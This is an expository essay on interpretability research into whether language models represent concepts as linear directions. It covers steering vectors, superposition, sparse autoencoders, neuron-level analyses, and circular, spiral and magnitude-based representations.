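The sum switches off both original tasks and switches on the third. For the first experiment, a single reading x is enough. The combination r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2) is 1 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 2, and shifting it by one step makes it respond only at 2. A real model needn't contain such tidy neurons. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers in the vector until the vector happens to have the desired effects.

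These results matter more for the hypothesis than the finding that weekdays are represented in a circle, because the 2024 definition allows circular representations but depends on addition and scaling.

### Are these the model's own features?

However, Hewitt's vectors may not be features. The hypothesis that every feature has a direction is compatible with some vectors changing a model's behaviour without representing features. Optimising one vector for four tasks may yield a vector that the model never produces when processing ordinary text, and the hypothesis doesn't predict how the model will respond to it.

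Hewitt anticipated this objection and sees no reason to consider vectors from averages or sparse autoencoders more natural than his own. He argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that optimised vectors steer better while keeping the text good. He invites anyone who thinks naturalness is crucial to define it and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, and he accepts that such a definition may exist.

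His point about quality is the weaker part of this answer, because a vector can be very effective even if the model doesn't normally use it. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to find tiny changes to photographs that made networks misclassify them. The changes worked extremely well, but to a person they looked like faint noise, not like the objects the networks then predicted.

His request for a definition is harder to dismiss. If researchers call a vector natural when it adds and scales properly, and unnatural when it doesn't, no experiment can count against the hypothesis. Difference-in-means vectors aren't obviously natural either, as the preferences for "A" or "B" in Tan and colleagues' experiments show. They also don't always add properly. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues mostly failed to steer several behaviours at once by combining their vectors into one, though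 adding the vectors at different places in the model was more promising. Failing to get both behaviours is less dramatic than getting an unrelated third one, but the naturalness objection doesn't explain it.

The best way to settle the dispute would be to observe the model without steering, both when it writes in a negative tone at a user's request and when it does the other three tasks. If its activations moved along Hewitt's vector by about the amount that steers for each task, the model itself would be using one direction for four unrelated things, and *intensity as scaling* would be false for features it uses. If its activations never moved that way, the objection would be much stronger.

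Researchers could also define a "natural" direction before testing the hypothesis. For example, they could require that the direction be found from several independent sets of texts, and that removing it stop the model from showing the behaviour on its own. They would then test how often such directions scale and add as the hypothesis predicts, over a range of strengths chosen in advance.

Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, checked whether steering vectors contain the matching features from a sparse autoencoder. Across 950 concepts, four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that steering vectors from any of these methods are the model's features. But the result depends on the quality of the autoencoder, which may have split a concept into several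 features or missed it.

### From behaviour back to representation

Successful steering shows that the later layers respond to a vector in a certain way on the inputs tested, but it doesn't follow that the model represents the concept along that vector. Hewitt's experiments clearly show the risk of making this inference, because the result at any one of his steering strengths, taken alone, would have looked like the discovery of a feature.

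A model's behaviour may change in proportion to the size of a small added vector, but this isn't strong evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues point out that many non-linear functions look linear over a short enough range, while the hypothesis requires the same direction to work across very different inputs.

The name of a steering vector can also be misleading. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four models during questionnaires about risk and during tasks that involved taking risks. They compared nine ways of making the vectors and found that largely separate directions controlled what the models said about their risk-taking and what they did. A researcher who used only the questionnaires might therefore have named a vector "risk-taking" even though it had little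 effect on the risks a model took.

Steering is better evidence about representation when a direction found in one setting also has the right effects in settings that weren't used to find it. The edits to the Othello board and the swap of *France* for *China* in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are evidence of this kind. An optimised vector could in principle pass such tests too, but they would have to use tasks it wasn't trained on.

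## Storing more directions than dimensions

Google's largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream of 5,376 numbers, but it can write about far more than 5,376 people, places and topics. If each of them has its own direction, the directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, because a space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the directions are only nearly perpendicular, and that their overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are present at once.

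This idea assumes that features are directions. A network that represented features by regions wouldn't run short of dimensions, since a single number can distinguish a thousand facts if each has its own interval. The number of dimensions becomes a limit when a network adds features together and later layers read them with linear maps, because linear maps can't read more independent features than there are dimensions without error.

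A space can hold many more directions than it has dimensions if a small error is acceptable. In the formula that Garg and colleagues derived for linear probes, the number of dimensions required grows with the logarithm of the number of possible features. Doubling the dimensions therefore squares the number of possible features, if the number present at once stays the same. If 1,000 dimensions were enough for a million features, 2,000 would be enough for about a trillion. Training may not find such an arrangement, even though the formula guarantees that one exists.

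### Five features in two dimensions

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues looked for such arrangements in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of feature strengths. The network compresses it into a shorter list h, then reconstructs it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction for one feature. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so Wᵀh contains the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The network then adds the constants b, called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

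The researchers varied the sparsity of the features, which is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. They also multiplied each feature's squared error during training by a number called its importance. In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before.

Without the ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present, but it represented more than five as the features became sparser. Some shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and other arrangements appeared at higher sparsity.

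With five features and two dimensions, one such arrangement is a regular pentagon. Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while non-neighbouring directions are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.81. If only A is present, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 reduces the two neighbours' readings to zero, the ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and A keeps a strength of 0.69.

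The same network does less well when two features that aren't neighbours appear together:

| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, both features vanish, and B appears although it is absent. This is called *interference*. If each feature is present 5% of the time, two or more appear together in only about 2% of inputs, so such mistakes add little to the total error. If each is present half the time, two or more appear together in 81% of inputs, and it would be better to drop three of the features.

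The toy-network experiments showed that ordinary training can produce superposition. They couldn't test whether features are directions, because the researchers chose the features and made the step from x to h linear. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### The plan of May 2023

If real models also use superposition, the sparse methods that Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 should find directions in them that people can interpret. Several of the same researchers announced a large, systematic attempt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), before the main results were available. They hoped either to find superposition in real models or to make "a significant update against this decoding approach", meaning that they would count failure as evidence against it.

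Earlier results were encouraging. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues had broken 300-dimensional word vectors into sums of up to five directions chosen from about 2,000, and many of the directions corresponded to recognisable topics. The note also credits a team with finding many interpretable features in transformers using a similar method. Anthropic's first attempts had suggested simple interpretations, but the researchers weren't convinced that these were the "fundamental truth" about the models.

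They also proposed a stricter test, which counts the total information needed to describe both the directions and the activations. A larger set of directions takes more information to write down, but it can shorten the description of each activation. In artificial data with a known number of features, the trade-off between error and total information turned sharply at that number. The researchers wrote that a similar turn in real data would be significant evidence of "real features". The best-known papers that followed relied more on whether people could make sense of the directions.

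### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation from a trained model and computes one number for each of many directions, often tens of thousands or more. As in the toy model, each number comes from a dot product, a bias and a ReLU. The autoencoder then multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts the directions to reduce both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the sum of the numbers, which is weighted by a constant that the researcher chooses.

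The second penalty favours sparse descriptions. Suppose an activation lies along feature B of the pentagon, 72 degrees from A. An autoencoder with a direction for B can describe it with a single 1, for a penalty of 1. An autoencoder with only the horizontal and vertical axes needs 0.31 of one and 0.95 of the other, for a penalty of 1.26. Over many inputs, this difference should push the learned directions towards those of the pentagon, although the autoencoder receives only pairs of numbers, without labels.

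### From a tiny transformer to Claude

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied this method to small language models and found directions that were easier to interpret than those from other methods. In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported similar results for a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and many other kinds of text. A rater scored how well a simple explanation fitted features and neurons, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

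In May 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to this version.

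The photographs are the best part of this evidence because images were not used to find the direction. The demonstration is weaker as a test of scaling, since it used one extreme setting and a feature that the team had picked from millions. But the prediction had plainly succeeded in one respect, because sparse methods found many directions in a large model that people could name and that affected its output.

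### Features that split, merge or go missing

The 2023 note had warned that a researcher who chose too many directions might split one true feature into several. This soon happened to Bricken and colleagues. Their smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three, including one that responded mainly to the digits and another to the letters. If the list of features changes with every increase in size, there is little reason to treat any one list as the model's own. A feature that takes up several dimensions could also look like a family of split features.

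Features can also absorb one another, as David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and the word *short* as (0, 1), so its activation at *short* is (1, 1). A penalty on total feature activation keeps autoencoders sparse. That penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 with both features, but only 1.41 with a single direction halfway between them. Training therefore favours a feature for *short* that includes the first letter, and the general "starts with S" feature does not activate on that word. The general feature seems to detect every word beginning with S until someone checks the exceptions. Because the sparsity penalty causes absorption, it would occur even in a perfectly linear model.

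Results can also change between training runs. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, but started from different random values, shared only about 30% of their features. This nearly meets one of the conditions under which the prediction would fail.

Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and argue that larger autoencoders recover more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. If so, many features from a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one, and a large autoencoder should contain both a general feature and its special cases. They found both patterns in autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. They tested only two embedding models, which turn a text into a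 single vector, so the result may not apply to chatbots. The result is compatible with the 30% figure if common features are stable and rare ones are not.

Autoencoders also leave part of every activation unexplained. Researchers can measure the damage by replacing a model's activations with the rebuilt ones and checking how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that this replacement at one layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He suggested that many people missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An autoencoder could miss half of a model's features and still add only a fraction of a unit to the model's prediction error.

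The missing features include some for London boroughs. Claude 3 Sonnet could list the boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even with their largest autoencoder.

Readable features aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned. Autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce features that score well on common measures of interpretability. Such a transformer has learned nothing, but its activations still reflect patterns in the text.

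### Losing to simple baselines

In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether autoencoder features were useful by building classifiers from them for 113 datasets. The tests included cases with few examples, unbalanced groups or wrong labels, where a good set of concepts ought to help most. The features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods such as logistic regression on the raw activations.

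Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result when detecting harmful requests. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on new kinds of request, while probes that used a few autoencoder features did noticeably worse on those. In March 2025 the team announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

These comparisons are evidence against the autoencoders more than against linear representation. The probes that outperformed them are also directions, and their success means the models did represent the concepts linearly. Probes require labelled examples, so they can't reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. Autoencoders may still help find such concepts, but none of these tests measured that.

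### Back to neurons

A year later, several researchers questioned whether anyone needed to search for hidden directions. Cammarata makes a similar case for language models. He thinks his team misread its main example of superposition in a vision network.

In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since a neuron can represent one thing when positive and another when negative. Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to how neurons grow during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters *iy* came to detect *diy*, and then *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain those letters.

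Unlike Cammarata's account, superposition implies that small networks should combine unrelated features. Cammarata trained versions of the vision network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions instead covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular types of car.

The 90% figure depends on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job. For example, another rater might have called *iy* and *do it yourself* two jobs.

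*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports more systematic tests on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's selectively used neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, though this was a fairly easy test because the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues found one dominant role for most neurons but accept that some are truly mixed.

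In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fired both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds *John* to the output in both cases, although it looks like a mixture of concepts when judged by its inputs alone.

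This is good evidence that researchers gave up on neurons too early, though it also changes what counts as a clean neuron. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still qualify if its contribution is the same each time. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so a single neuron rarely holds a whole fact.

The anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in prediction error at 2.9%. The share of neurons fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is a lot to read for one token, even if each neuron is clear. The group hasn't yet tested Cammarata's 90% claim.

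Sparse autoencoders have this problem too. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how a model reached an answer and found that neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features.

### What clean neurons would leave standing

If Cammarata is right, researchers don't have to untangle the neurons to find the features, but linear representation still holds because neurons are directions too. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, which is the 2022 formula with neurons as the features. They also used these vectors for steering, and the vectors worked about as well as those from trained methods.

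*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes two ideas that people often treat as one. Polysemanticity means that a neuron responds to several features, while superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose two features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) across two neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the two directions are at right angles and fit in the two available dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition. A network in which some neurons respond to only one feature could also still have superposition elsewhere.

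The residual stream is the most likely place for a model to store more directions than dimensions. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, which all add vectors to the same 5,376 dimensions. Unless most of those vectors are near-copies of one another, they must overlap. No probe could recover the separate strengths of 286,000 active neurons from 5,376 numbers, so later layers must respond to sums of many neurons' contributions. The directions that matter in the residual stream needn't belong to any single neuron.

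Linsefors (2026) defends this division in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even with a perfect list of features, the narrow residual stream would create connections between unrelated features, like the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. Anyone reading a model's weights would then have to separate these accidental connections from the useful ones.

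### Predicting mistakes from overlaps

If features interfere when their directions overlap, a model should make more mistakes on questions that combine overlapping concepts. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Concept Search* with two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They used only questions whose separate steps the model answered correctly. In this example, the steps are who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They saved the model's activations for each step separately. Before asking the combined question, they used the absolute cosine between the two activations to predict whether the model would fail. A higher value meant that failure was more likely.

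Llama 3.2 3B failed on 78.4% of the combined questions, so picking questions at random would find failures at the same rate. The forecast had an average precision of 87.3%. Average precision is the share of selected questions that the model failed, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. The forecast was therefore better than chance, but the correlation between overlap and correct answers was only −0.21.

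The result also depended on a correction. Activations for similar kinds of prompt form clusters, and Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's average before measuring the overlap. Without this step, precision fell to 77.8%, slightly worse than chance, and the correlation became positive, at 0.18. They reasonably explain that overlap predicted failure within each pair of clusters, but that the pairs differed in difficulty and typical overlap, which hid the pattern in the combined data. Still, they identified the clusters by looking at plots, so someone else might have drawn them differently.

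Lu and colleagues also used the method to predict whether a model would fail on factual questions in other languages. They measured how much the activation for the English version of a question overlapped with directions typical of text in the other language. For Llama 3.2 3B, the predictions were better than chance in all ten languages, with correlations ranging from −0.29 for Dutch to −0.08 for Chinese.

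Common concepts might be easier to combine, whatever their directions. Lu and colleagues tested this in small transformers trained on artificial commands such as "jump twice", where they knew all the training data. In 11 of 13 settings, overlap correlated more strongly with mistakes than word frequency or co-occurrence did. They also compared 75 models trained on identical data from different random starting values. For each model, they ranked how well the overlaps from all 75 forecast its mistakes, with 75 as the best rank. The model's own overlaps ranked 42 on average, against 38 by chance. The geometry therefore added a little information beyond the training data.

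Interference is a plausible cause of these mistakes, but the experiments don't isolate it. Lu and colleagues compared whole activations, which contain much more than the two concepts, and similar activations might accompany mistakes for another reason. A more direct test would move the representations of two overlapping concepts apart inside the model and check whether the model then answers the combined question correctly.

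## Concepts stored as circles, spirals and magnitudes

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions, but in its original form it still gives each feature one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found exceptions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which represent the seven days of the week in order around one circle and the twelve months around another.

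### A circle that doesn't split

Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1:

| Day | Position |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Engels and colleagues defined when a feature with several dimensions, such as a circle, is a real unit rather than just two ordinary features, one horizontal and one vertical. A feature is *reducible* if some shift and rotation of the axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent parts. Dog breeds could be parts that are never active together, if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions one breed at a time. A feature is *irreducible* if no choice of axes splits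 it in either way.

The circle of days is irreducible. If the first number is −0.90, the second must be 0.43 or −0.43, so the two numbers aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Both numbers are also nonzero for most days.

Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature came to splitting. For the days in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information at every rotation, while independent coordinates would share none. One part of a feature of the dog-breed kind would often be zero, so they also looked for the narrow band across the plane that contained the most points. The best band contained 47.5% of the points, less than the best band for a typical candidate.

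Engels and colleagues found the candidates by grouping a sparse autoencoder's directions into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity and scoring each cluster. The clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. The team found few other high-scoring clusters that they could interpret, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

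### Two days after Monday

On a seven-point circle, moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, or about 103 degrees. This rotation sends (x, y) to (−0.22x − 0.97y, 0.97x − 0.22y). Monday, at (1, 0), goes to (−0.22, 0.97), which is Wednesday. Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97), goes to (1, 0), which is Monday.

As with months, no fixed offset can move every day forward by two. The offset from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.22, 0.97), and adding it to Saturday gives about (−1.44, 0), which points halfway between Thursday and Friday instead of to Monday.

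Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circle. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 got 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions right despite having both circles, so a circle alone doesn't make a model good at calendar arithmetic.

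The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's name to the day's position on the circle. They moved the activation to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from the other day. They also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral uses the angle to determine the day.

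In his 2024 update for Anthropic, Olah suggested that a model placing midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of a continuous feature. Engels and colleagues report something similar in Mistral, where the activation for "very late" on a given day lies towards the next day on the circle and the activation for "very early" lies towards the previous day.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does calendar arithmetic by adding numbers rather than by rotating the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. At the position where the model adds the numbers, a circle for the answer does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

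To test this account, Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that holds the result of a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then output the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never output a month. The copied activation often produced the correct sum even when the model had answered the question about months incorrectly. The model therefore represents the month on a circle at the start and end of the calculation, but works with numbers in between.

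### Numbers on a spiral

The numbers aren't on a single line either. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the whole numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They described each number by one coordinate that grows steadily and by its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. A line and one circle together make a spiral, or helix. On the ten-step circle, 7, 17 and 27 have the same position, and the line separates them. (The two-step circle has only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, so it is really a single direction.)

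Circles are useful for addition. On the ten-step circle, 6 is six tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Together they make one full turn plus four tenths, and the four tenths gives the last digit of 14. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J copies the spirals for both numbers to the end of the prompt, combines them into a spiral for the sum in layers 14 to 18, and reads the answer from that spiral in later layers.

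They tested the description by changing the first number in an addition problem, then replacing the new number's activation with the one the fitted spiral gives for the original number. The table shows how much this raised GPT-J's score for the original answer at the best layer.

| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Full original activation | 8.34 |
| Spiral | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
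| Nine directions of greatest variance | 6.13 |
| Polynomial curve | 3.09 |

The spiral recovered most of the effect with nine coordinates, and the circles mattered much more than the line. But the nine directions of greatest variance did better than the spiral on division by five, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something the spiral leaves out.

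### Why a line bends

A model can represent a quantity along a curve rather than a single direction, even when a linear probe predicts that quantity almost perfectly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variation in this count, but the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation.

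Researchers call such a curve or surface a *feature manifold*. The model uses this one to predict line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted the six dimensions, the model's predictions got much worse only where a line break should come next. When they replaced the activation's position in these dimensions with the average position for another count, the model broke the line in a different place.

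Storing numbers along a curve can let a linear reading pick out a middle value. If a model stores the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at those positions on a straight line, any linear reading rises or falls steadily, so it can't be highest for 2. If the model instead stores each number z as the point (z, z²), the reading 4z − z² gives 3, 4 and 3, which is highest for 2. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give this kind of argument for why models bend features into extra dimensions. They also found that the circles for days and months in Mistral look less circular in three dimensions, because they weave up and down.

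Gurnee and colleagues explain the bends as a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions, while a single line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A rippling curve keeps them fairly distinct in only six dimensions.

Another explanation comes from the text. Karkada and colleagues derived the loop of months from a theory in which each main component of the word vectors is a wave along the calendar or timeline. The slowest waves are the strongest, and the faster ones add ripples. Years don't return to the start, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can still estimate the year by taking a weighted sum of the waves, which helps explain why probes for dates work so well even though time isn't stored along a single line.

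In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend this theory to other kinds of symmetry. The extended theory also accounts for a sphere that language models use to represent celestial objects.

Curves complicate the use of sparse autoencoders. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an autoencoder can capture a curve, either with a small group of directions that together span it or with many features that each cover one stretch. Gurnee and colleagues found the second pattern in Claude, where one feature was active at counts of about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. Someone who saw only these features might not realise that they belong to one quantity.

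### Different meanings at different strengths

On all these circles and curves, a longer vector in the same direction can still mean more of the same thing. Writing for Anthropic in January 2024, Brian Chen and Chris Olah described a case in which a larger magnitude meant something different. In a small one-layer transformer, one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the *m* in *diplomacy*. No other neuron distinguished the two cases, but the model still used this one correctly, predicting continuations such as *was* after weak firing and *acy* after strong firing.

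Chen and Olah explained how a softmax can read such a code. Let a neuron's activation x be 1, 2 or 3 for three unrelated features A, B and C, and let their scores be x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

| x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

Each feature has the highest score at its own value of x. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would make the model almost certain each time.

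This directly contradicts the linear representation hypothesis, but the transformer was unusual. The researchers had trained it to use very few neurons at once and replaced its residual stream with the neurons' output, which severely limited its performance. In a related model that kept its residual stream, they found a neuron that responded to three different kinds of text. The rest of the residual stream held the information that distinguished them, so the strength of the neuron's response did not have to encode it.

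### Order stored in layers

The strictest counterexample is a recurrent network without this restriction. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The network had to hold the whole sequence in one hidden state. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 numbers in that state, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly.

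These small networks use the same direction for a symbol wherever it appears, and store its place in the sequence by size. Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model in which each symbol is added at 0.4 times the size of the one before. Let *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1). The sequence *aba* then becomes

1 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.16 × (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

The number for *a* is larger, so the network outputs *a*. It then takes *a* as its next input and subtracts (1, 0), leaving (0.16, 0.4). The number for *b* is now larger, so the network outputs *b* and subtracts 0.4 × (0, 1). This leaves (0.16, 0), and the network outputs the final *a*. Csordás and colleagues compare this process to peeling an onion.

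No linear probe can read the second symbol from the full state. For three-symbol sequences, the two numbers always add up to 1.56, so the first number contains all the information:

| Sequences | First number | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|
| *aaa*, *aab* | 1.56, 1.40 | *a* |
| *aba*, *abb* | 1.16, 1.00 | *b* |
| *baa*, *bab* | 0.56, 0.40 | *a* |
| *bba*, *bbb* | 0.16, 0 | *b* |

The second symbol changes back and forth as the first number falls, so no single cutoff separates *a* from *b*. Adding dimensions doesn't help the probe as long as *a* and *b* keep the same two directions in every position.

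The trained networks produce the shrinking sizes with gates, which control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In the small networks, all the gates close gradually and in unison. In the largest, different gates close sharply at different times, which reserves part of the state for each position.

Csordás and colleagues tested these accounts by trying to change one symbol in the stored sequence. One edit replaced a linear subspace for that position, and another replaced subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. A third, the onion edit, added the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled to the magnitude for that position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked.

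| Numbers in the state | Single-symbol subspace | Pair subspaces | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion edit also works in large networks that have linear codes, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one is that the onion edit worked on them and the linear edits failed. With 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered about 1% of sequences and an ordinary nonlinear probe 4%, while a probe that peeled off one symbol at a time recovered 97%.

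As a further control, the researchers trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, and so couldn't peel off the symbols. With 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 89% of sequences from these networks, so linear methods can work at this size. The onion saves space when peeling is possible, because it needs only 30 directions, while a separate direction for every symbol in every position would take 270.

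### Refinement or retreat

The usual reply to the circles is that they still count as linear because they lie in a plane, two dot products give a day's position in it, and the model can add the result to other features. A linear probe can even pick out a single day. The dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a cutoff of 0.8 separates Tuesday from the rest. Olah's 2024 redefinition keeps addition and scaling and drops only the requirement that each feature be one-dimensional.

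Engels and colleagues accept this. They changed their paper's title from *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and they explain in a footnote that their features are linear in one sense but not the other. Lee and colleagues still list circles and spirals as counterexamples, although their proposed definition seems to allow these shapes because it permits a linear map with several outputs, such as one score for each day of the week.

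The new version of the hypothesis is a refinement because it can still be refuted. Under it, a vector's length cannot change which concept the vector represents, and adding two features cannot produce an unrelated third. The onion and the *diplomacy* neuron are counterexamples to the rule about length.

However, saying that a feature lies in a linear subspace is informative only if the subspace is small, because the whole activation space is itself a linear subspace. If the seven days of the week occupied six dimensions in general position, a linear probe could separate any group of days from the rest. The claim is informative when seven days fit in two dimensions, or 150 character counts fit in six. A useful version of the hypothesis would therefore need to limit the number of dimensions before researchers look at the data.

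The revised hypothesis also lacks much of the original's appeal. If a concept lies along a curve of unknown shape instead of a single direction, a researcher has to find the shape before measuring or changing the concept, and a vector that moves an activation forward along the curve at one point may move it backward at another. The original prediction that each feature is one direction failed, even if the revised hypothesis is correct.

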